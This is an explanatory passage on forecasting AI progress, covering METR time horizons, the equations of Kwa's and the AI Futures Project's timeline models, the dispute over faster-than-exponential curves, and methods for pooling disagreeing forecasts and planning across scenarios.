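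The same test results can imply different rates of progress, depending on the measure used. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives its data on human reliability little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so the 1.9-month figure is not safe to extrapolate. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes makes progress through that range look faster than it was. Systems had passed that range by the end of 2024, so it can't explain the rapid growth since.

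### When the causes of progress change

Extending any curve assumes that the causes of past growth will keep working the same way. Todd lists four possible explanations for Mythos Preview's apparent lead over the trend. The lead could be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind. Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. AI systems could be learning general skills that let them handle ever longer tasks. Finally, AI could already be speeding up Anthropic's research. The first two explanations imply a return to the old pace, while the last two imply continued acceleration.

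Todd considered the first two most plausible. METR later investigated Anthropic, ruled out faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. This evidence came from inside the company and could not have been obtained by fitting curves to public scores.

Some causes have limits that can be estimated in advance. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown because of one such limit, on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took up 1% of compute spending and that share grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100% in two years. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. This limit would not be visible in the time horizons until developers reached it.

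The general-skills explanation is the main theoretical reason to expect a curve that bends upwards. METR (2026) thinks there is a good argument that growth in time horizons must eventually accelerate, because an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. One of Todd's readers doubts that the skills carry over so easily, since a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks is still not ready to lead a project lasting several years. Neither argument shows when or how sharply horizons would accelerate. METR notes that there is little data on this, although the AI Futures Project's forecast is highly sensitive to it.

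### How far ahead the tests reach

Six months is a short time to rule out a curve. In the invented example at the start, the S-curve would reach 21 hours after six months, the curve with a constant doubling time 28 hours, and the accelerating curve 37 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, would cover all three. After a year, the curves would differ by about a factor of two, and good measurements of several systems could begin to distinguish them.

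Early judgments about which curve is right can therefore be misleading. In August 2025, tdko called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve in the scenario *AI 2027*, which had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. No system met that deadline, but Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a measured 80% horizon of about four hours, only about four months later than the curve predicted.

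Epoch AI's main test covered forecasts six months ahead, and its longest covered 12 months. At that range, the evidence is strong enough to reject a constant pace since 2023 on three of the four measures, and later systems have ruled out ceilings of a few hours. The evidence doesn't yet show which accelerating curve is right, or whether the pace is instead steady at the new, faster rate. The predicted dates for a 125-year horizon are several years away, and nobody has tested any of these curves that far ahead. The first reasoning system appeared in September 2024, so even a three-year forecast of such systems' progress can't be checked before September 2027.

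## Why timeline models give different dates

A timeline model estimates the date of a milestone by calculating progress from its causes, such as staff, computing power and the share of research that AI can do, rather than by extending a curve. Two such models can be based on mostly the same reasoning and still give dates years apart.

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It has 33 parameters and uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will fully automate coding. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simplified version with 8 parameters in a research note for METR. His version doesn't use time horizons, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032.

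### Kwa's two equations

The first equation gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and the second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

yearly increase in *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Algorithmic efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
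| *C* | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| *L* | Human research staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *f* | Share of research tasks automated | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How strongly progress responds to labour (α) and compute (ζ) | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12% to 35% of it |
| β | How fast further gains get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
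| *E* | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from *f* in January 2026 |
| *v* | How fast automation rises with effective compute | 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2 |

The term *L* / (1 − *f*) reflects the assumption that people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% automation each gets 100 times as many. But α is small, so research productivity rises much less than labour does. With α at 0.21, the middle of its range, 100 times the labour makes research only 2.6 times as productive.

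The exponent β slows progress by making later efficiency gains harder. At a middle value of 0.65, a fivefold gain in efficiency makes the next gain of the same proportion 2.85 times as hard.

Like the fivefold gain in efficiency, the other values are educated guesses, and the whole exercise took Kwa about 15 hours.

### From effective compute to automation

The second equation is easier to use as odds. The odds that AI can do a given task, *f* / (1 − *f*), equal (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*. They are even at 50% automation and 99 to 1 at 99%. If effective compute kept growing at Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year, the time from 50% to 99% would be

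years = ln 99 × (1/*v*) / ln 13

This gives 2.7 years at one end of Kwa's range for *v* and 7.5 years at the other. In the full equations, the growth rate of efficiency changes over time. The last column below comes from solving those equations in half-year steps from January 2026, starting at 50% automation, with the other parameters in the middle of their ranges.

| 1/*v* | Increase in effective compute needed | Years at a fixed 13-fold | Years in the full equations |
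|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000-fold | 2.7 | about 2.6 |
| 4.2 | about 240 million-fold | 7.5 | about 10.5 |

If automation rises quickly, it adds enough labour to offset the growing difficulty of new gains, so the date hardly changes. If it rises slowly, the extra labour arrives too late to offset that difficulty, and the assumed slowdown in hiring and compute after 2029 covers most of the period and adds about three years. A low β, which means that gains get harder more slowly, would shorten the wait in both cases. At a β of 0.3, a fivefold gain in efficiency makes the next one only 1.6 times as hard, so efficiency grows faster each year at first.

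A *sensitivity analysis* changes one parameter at a time to see how much the result changes. In Kwa's analysis, β and 1/*v* affect the date most. Even a β of 0.9 gives a median date of 2034, and Kwa finds that only high values of both β and 1/*v* would delay 99% automation beyond 2036.

Code output at Anthropic gives a rough check on *v*. The method that Kwa later applied to it puts researcher uplift at 1.58 in late 2025 and 2.83 in the second quarter of 2026. If uplift equals 1 / (1 − *f*), as this simple model assumes, automation rose from 37% to 65% in about half a year. 1/*v* is then 1.1 if effective compute grew 13-fold a year, or 2.2 if it grew 169-fold a year (twice as fast on a logarithmic scale). Both values are near the fast end of Kwa's range or beyond it. But if much of the new code had little value, automation rose less and 1/*v* is higher.

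The equation also assumes that the last tasks to be automated follow the same curve as the first, and no data exist to test this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that an overall view should be less certain than the model's output.

### What the larger model adds

The AI Futures Model contains the same loop, in which better AI does more research and research makes better AI. It differs in several assumptions:

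| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the ability needed | A time horizon | The share of tasks automated in January 2026 |
| Growth in time horizons | Can be faster than exponential | Not used |
| Highest possible automation | All coding | Approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight | None |
| Speed of AI on automated tasks | Starts somewhat above human speed, then rises | Never holds up research |
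| Labour and compute | Slight complements | Cobb-Douglas |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not modelled separately |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the AI Futures Model, it drives most of the progress after coding is automated. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, so it is of little use for forecasting progress in that period.

The upper limit a model sets on automation changes what its dates mean. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding automation levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level of ability. On Kwa's curve, the same point corresponds to about 95%. At 13-fold growth, going from 95% to 99% takes another 1.0 to 2.7 years, depending on *v*. Part of any gap between the two models' dates therefore comes from the level of automation each uses as its endpoint.

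Substitution between tasks has a smaller effect than its formula suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit on research capacity when AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. In the notation used here, the limit is

*L* / (1 − *f*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. At σ = 0 this is Kwa's *L* / (1 − *f*). The AI Futures Model's default corresponds to a σ of one third, which makes the exponent 1.5. At 99% automation, Kwa's expression multiplies labour by 100 and the other limit by 1,000. With α at 0.21, however, that tenfold difference in labour makes research only 1.6 times as productive.

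### A parameter worth 21 years

One parameter of the AI Futures Model sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date comes from assuming that every doubling needs the same proportional increase in effective compute.

A simple example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of 125 working years and today's horizon is 5 hours, so the milestone is 15.6 doublings away. If each doubling takes five months, the wait is 78 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 40 months. In the actual model, a doubling's difficulty is the effective compute it requires, and compute grows more slowly in later years. Doublings that need more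 compute therefore also fall in years of slower growth, which widens the gap between the two waits.

The size of the effect also depends on the other settings. With the settings Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in December 2025, switching to a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. When the starting doubling time was also cut to about four months, the date was 2030. Changing one parameter at a time would miss this interaction.

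Kwa dropped time horizons because they seemed too poorly defined to settle this parameter. The AI Futures Project has since accepted much of the criticism and now gives most weight to a version based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A three-parameter version shows the idea. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

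Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which give 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters much less than it does in forecasts based on time horizons, where a plausible threshold could be a working month or more than a century.

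Present uplift, however, now matters a great deal. A value of 1.4 makes the wait 28 months, and 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, makes it 44 months. The estimated doubling time also depends partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff exaggerated more as the tools improved, the trend would look steeper than it was.

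### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

The argument over the shape of the horizon trend began with an earlier forecasting model, published in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. One version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Its forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In the model, AI's help with research sped up progress further.

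They expected such a curve partly because horizons might eventually become infinite, and partly because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

The computational physicist titotal objected that this curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. When a reader cut the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

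Past data did not clearly favor this curve either. titotal fitted it and another faster-than-exponential curve to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. The simulations also kept the 10% figure fixed, with no allowance for uncertainty. Even the "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially, because the simulations applied the same speed-up from AI research to every curve.

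titotal found a more basic problem in the forecasters' preferred method. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. They replied that the curve had informed their choices and agreed to make this clear.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also conceded that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical results. They withdrew one argument for faster growth and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But they defended using judgement where data are missing, and argued that the case for faster growth is strongest at long horizons. They think going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is far easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that without any built-in acceleration, they would consider superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much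 less likely, but would still put the probability above 10%.

titotal is right that the data could not justify that particular curve, and a simulation with thousands of runs can make a chosen number look like a measured one. But an exponential extended to horizons of many years is also a choice, as the tests of curve shape show. The argument from infinite horizons is weaker than it first appears. METR scores absolute success, and people also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI system could beat everyone at every length and still have a finite horizon. The argument that long tasks need few extra skills is better, but nobody has measured how those extra skills change with length.

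### Can labour replace compute?

Timeline models also disagree about how well research labour can stand in for computing power. If AI supplied vastly more labour, researchers might design experiments so carefully that they needed fewer of them. Or they might run out of compute to test their ideas. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose that labour grows 100-fold, compute stays fixed, and labour starts with 23.5% of the weight, the middle of Kwa's range. Leaving aside diminishing returns to research as a whole, output rises as follows:

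| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 2.3-fold |
| 1 (Kwa's model) | 3.0-fold |
| 2.58 | 13-fold |

The last value comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which tried to estimate σ from companies' behaviour. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee. The more strongly the ratio of compute to staff responds to relative prices, the higher the estimate of σ. The data consisted of 27 yearly observations in total from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

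Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

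The results reverse because the two measures have opposite price trends. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share on compute in both calculations. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes if compute was getting cheaper, as in the first calculation, and complements if it was getting more expensive, as in the second.

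The data can't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies choose that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of that calculation's equation, so the equation's very close fit is not good evidence for it.

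Whitfill and Wu also derive when research would accelerate without limit after AI could fully replace human researchers, with compute held fixed. Combining their conditions with Kwa's parameter ranges shows how much depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Within Kwa's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β below 0 | Never |
| 1 | α greater than β | Rarely, since α is at most 0.35 and β at least 0.3 |
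| Above 1 | α + ζ greater than β | In most cases |

The same parameter has much less effect on the date of 99% automation, because compute and labour grow together in Kwa's model and their ratio changes by only 10- to 100-fold over the period. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will automate research but expect very different things to happen afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues, who call the evidence on substitution inconclusive, tried to bypass the problem. They ask how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity, whatever the mechanism. Progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or compute if

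return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The index gains 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. Each point must then raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's reported fourfold uplift, spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, comes to 9% a point, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

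That conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If efficiency grew sixfold a year with the same inputs, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and at tenfold to about 7%. An uplift of 2.5, however, would mean only 6% per point, which is below the threshold in every case. The average since early 2025 may also understate the effect of the latest points, because AI's contribution has been growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the effect of greater capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their analysis and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

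### Tracing a gap to its source

The best way to diagnose a gap between two timeline models is to align their targets, then their parameter values, then their equations, recalculating both dates after each change. If aligning the targets closes the gap, the models didn't really disagree. If using the same parameter values closes it, better measurements could settle the disagreement. Any remaining gap comes from the equations, and more precise estimates of the same parameters won't remove it.

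In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. With every parameter in the middle of its range, Kwa's equations give 99% automation around the end of 2032, more than four years later. Lowering the target to 95%, which is roughly equivalent to full coding automation, moves Kwa's date to early 2030 and closes more than half the gap. If automation also starts at 50% in January 2026 and 1/*v* is 2.1, both within Kwa's ranges, the same equations give mid-2028, which matches Kokotajlo's median.

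Kokotajlo and Kwa may not disagree about exactly those values, since other combinations could produce the same date. Their targets also still differ slightly, because the Automated Coder covers only coding and Kwa's percentage covers all AI research. Even so, the comparison suggests that the most useful evidence is what share of research AI can already do and how quickly that share rises as AI systems improve.

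The order of the steps affects how much of the gap each one explains. With growth held fixed, lowering the target from 99% to 95% moves the forecast date 2.7 years earlier if 1/*v* is 4.2, but only one year earlier if it is 1.5. A forecaster should therefore try more than one order and report the range.

The AI Futures Project similarly compared its *AI 2027* model with the model that replaced it. With median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before the milestone. New parameter estimates, slower growth in staff and compute, and the addition of compute for experiments each added roughly one year. Most of the change therefore came from how the forecasters modelled research rather than from new measurements of AI systems.

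## Combining forecasts that disagree

Disagreements between two forecasting models often trace back to an assumption that nobody can yet test. A forecaster who still needs an answer can combine the forecasts, while a planner can prepare for each one separately. Combining makes sense only if the forecasts are of the same target. The average of a date for automated coding and a date for automated office work would not be a forecast of either.

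### Averaging probabilities

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 10%, 40% and 70%. The simplest pool is the average:

pooled probability = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

This gives 40%. Another common rule converts each probability to odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), and takes their geometric mean:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The three odds are 0.111, 0.667 and 2.333. Their product is 0.173, and its cube root is 0.557, which converts back to a probability of 0.557 / 1.557, or about 36%.

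The rules differ much more when someone is nearly certain. If the most sceptical forecaster said 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would be 37%, but the geometric mean of odds would give 10%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

The average is the right answer if one of the forecasters is correct and each is equally likely to be the one. With the average, the pooled chances for 2027 and 2028 also add up to the pooled chance for the two years together. The geometric mean of odds does not guarantee this, which makes it awkward for forecasts of dates, but it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the plain average, the three forecasters would reach 53% if they updated first and pooled afterwards, but 57% if they pooled first.

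### Averaging dates and mixing distributions

Suppose that one forecaster is sure the milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and another is sure it will arrive between 2037 and 2039. Averaging their earliest, middle and latest dates gives a range of 2032 to 2034, which both of them rule out. A *mixture* averages the probabilities for each date instead:

chance by date *t* = *w*₁ × *F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *F*₂(*t*) + …

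Here *F*₁(*t*) is the probability the first forecaster gives that the milestone has arrived by *t*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, the mixture assigns a 50% chance to each of the two original ranges and no chance to the years between them.

The variance of a mixture is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance between their mean dates. Averaging dates roughly removes the second term, so the result looks as if the forecasters had agreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a monthly survey of 339 experts, attributes about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Dropping the half that comes from disagreement would make the pooled range about 30% too narrow.

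The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the Automated Coder show where disagreement can hide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give these dates, each assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
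| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Average of the dates | February 2027 | December 2028 | May 2050 |

The medians are 26 months apart, but the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a little over a 10% chance that there will still be no Automated Coder in January 2030. Halstead puts the chance at 40% and Lifland at 50%, so weighting the three equally gives about 33%. The combined forecast also gives at least a 3% chance of a date after October 2070, because Lifland's forecast gives that a 10% chance and has a third of the weight.

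### Weighting by past accuracy

Equal weights ignore any difference in quality. *Bayesian model averaging* starts with a weight for each model and revises it after every observation:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to what happened

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and the forecaster rescales the new weights to add up to 1. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and an event occurs that the first model gave a 4% chance and the second gave 20%. The second model now has five times the weight of the first, or 83% of the total.

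This method assumes that one of the models is true, and as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on a single model even if every candidate is wrong. *Stacking* drops that assumption. It chooses the weights with which the mixture would have best predicted results held back from fitting, by maximising

sum over tests of log(*w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first model gave to the actual result of a test.

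Suppose model A gave 60% to the actual result in six tests and 10% in five others, while model B gave 10% in the first six and 60% in the other five. Bayesian averaging gives A a weight of 86%, while stacking gives it 56%. With ten times as many tests in the same proportions, Bayesian averaging favours A by about 60 million to one. Stacking still gives A 56%, which is sensible because each model does well on the tests where the other does badly.

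Neither method is much use with the records available in AI forecasting. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves for time horizons covered only four separate six-month periods. If A and B each won two of four tests, stacking would give them equal weights. If A won three, its weight would be 85% with stacking and 97% with Bayesian averaging. The weights would therefore depend largely on one result, which could depend on one unusual release. They would also reflect skill at six-month forecasts, while the disagreement is about dates several years away.

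A more basic problem is that all the candidates may be wrong in the same direction. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their three August distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large. A weighted average of the three would also have given it less than 4%, whatever the weights.

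Lifland and colleagues responded with a form of Bayesian updating within one model. They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a match to a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the median later. This method uses the evidence efficiently if the model's equations are right, but if they are wrong, the few remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. The team looked for an explanation of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

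Weighting forecasters by their records is more promising when many questions resolve quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a pool of the ten best AI forecasting systems scored 0.26 points per question below professional forecasters, a gap that was not statistically significant. A pool of all 274 systems scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Leaving out weak forecasters can therefore help more than adding extra ones.

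But a good record in one field may not carry over to another. *Superforecasters*, people who predicted unusually well in geopolitical tournaments, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Weighting forecasters by geopolitical accuracy would therefore have made an AI forecast worse.

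### Why ten models may be worth two

Averaging reduces error because independent mistakes partly cancel. Shared mistakes don't. If *n* forecasts each have an error variance of *s*², and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, then

error variance of the average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Adding forecasts shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the typical error of the average as a share of one forecast's error:

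| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 74% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 91% | 89% |

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of those forecasts is worth at most two independent ones. Models fitted to METR's time horizons are likely to have highly correlated errors. A straight line and a quadratic give different dates, but if METR has overestimated the newest systems' horizons, both dates will be too early. Including similar models also distorts the weights. In an equally weighted pool of one model based on horizons and one based on programmers' productivity, adding a second horizon model raises the horizon data's share from half to two thirds without adding any new evidence.

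According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder gave basically the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident. But the methods differ only in how they set the ability that an Automated Coder needs. All three then use the same forecasting model, with the same staff and compute projections, to work out when AI will reach that ability. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against a badly chosen horizon threshold, but none against an error in the compute projections, which would move all three dates together. Lifland had also looked at the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

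The November update has the same weakness. Its methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a narrow range for this field. But METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single influence on the forecasters, and another method extrapolates Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

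Measuring *r* requires a record of past errors, and almost no such record exists for forecasts like these. Forecasters can still list the data and assumptions each model uses, and count models whose lists mostly overlap as a single model.

### Adjusting a model by hand

The AI Futures Project's forecasters each adjust their model's output and publish the result as an "all things considered" forecast. The August dates above are forecasts of this kind. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The second cut is larger in odds, from almost 9 to 1 down to 4 to 1. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier because events seemed to be following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its speed.

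The case for such adjustments is that forecasters know things their model leaves out. For example, the model assumes that data and algorithms progress at the same pace, and Lifland has reason to doubt this. Halstead knew that the compute projections were eight months old and probably too low. He had also seen early results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. It would be odd to ignore such evidence just because the model has no parameter for it.

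Lifland also cites a precedent. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he thought his own date looked more accurate. This is weak support because no superhuman coder has arrived yet, so the comparison is only between one forecast and later forecasts.

The argument against allowing for unknown mistakes is that the allowance usually makes the forecast date later, although the mistakes could be in either direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both set their dates later than the model's. Evidence since then has favored earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August. By November 2026, all the forecasters thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately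 slowed development.

Hand adjustments can also count the same impression twice, because the forecaster's judgement already influences the model's parameters. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. If he had then moved the final date earlier because coding agents impressed him, he would have used the same evidence again.

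Halstead handled a later stage in a way that is easier to check. He thought the model was missing some factors that would slow progress and some that would speed it up between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, so he limited how long this stage could last in the simulations. Each simulation gets a maximum chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and a quarter of the simulations also get a minimum of six months. The numbers are still guesses, but anyone can change them and rerun the simulations, which isn't possible with a curve redrawn by eye.

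### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people about AI. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists the members as more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. LEAP also surveys the general public. Because the panel's membership stays largely the same, a change in the results is more likely to come from members revising their views than from a difference in who was surveyed.

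The survey of April and May 2026 defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

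The experts' 2050 date for AGI assumes that AGI happens this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance of that gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the date with even odds in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The question also asks when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so a member who expects slow agreement will give a later date than for AGI itself.

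The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. If the half-and-half split from the panel's 2025 report also applies here, the range for the whole pool is about 1.4 times as wide, or 37 years.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less on questions about the nearer future, but their differences with the public were no smaller. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

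LEAP also asked its members, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half. Of those who answered both times, 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. The smaller gap between the groups' averages therefore doesn't mean that the members as a whole agree more.

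There is little evidence that discussion narrows such gaps. In an earlier tournament on existential risks, the institute gave forecasters incentives to persuade one another, but they had not converged after months of debate. The three AI Futures Project forecasters work together and use one model, yet their August 90% dates were 40 years apart. In November they moved their dates in the same direction within days of new evidence. This suggests that debate is more useful for identifying which evidence would change people's minds than for persuading them.

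LEAP's results can become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a later survey, but it is about AI's benefits. The AGI dates above were forecast before METR's November assessment, so pooling them with later forecasts would mix disagreement with differences in information.

### Planning for several futures

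Some planners don't need a pooled forecast. Bengio and colleagues treat three courses of AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at the current rate, or speed up dramatically because AI helps with research. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

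Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They look for plans that are robust to shocks and easy to change. These plans can differ from plans made for a pooled date. Suppose two models are equally credible, one puts a milestone in 2028 and the other in 2040, and being unprepared when it arrives causes a loss of 100 units.

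| Plan | Cost if 2028 | Cost if 2040 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare by the average date, 2034 | 110 | 10 | 60 |
| Prepare partly now, and fully if a warning sign appears | 35 | 15 | 25 |

Planning for 2034 is the worst choice on average, even though it is halfway between the two forecasts. The pooled probability doesn't cause this problem, since the last column uses even odds. A single date is misleading when the forecasts form separate clusters, or when being late does far more harm than being early. A single probability can also be misleading if the decision would change it. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance helps decision-makers only a little in judging whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking for forecasts under each option instead, such as with and without a new investment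 programme.

The staged plan in the table depends on the government noticing the warning sign. If it missed the sign in the 2028 case, it would pay 115 instead of 35. If the chance of missing it is more than one in eight, preparing fully now is cheaper on average.

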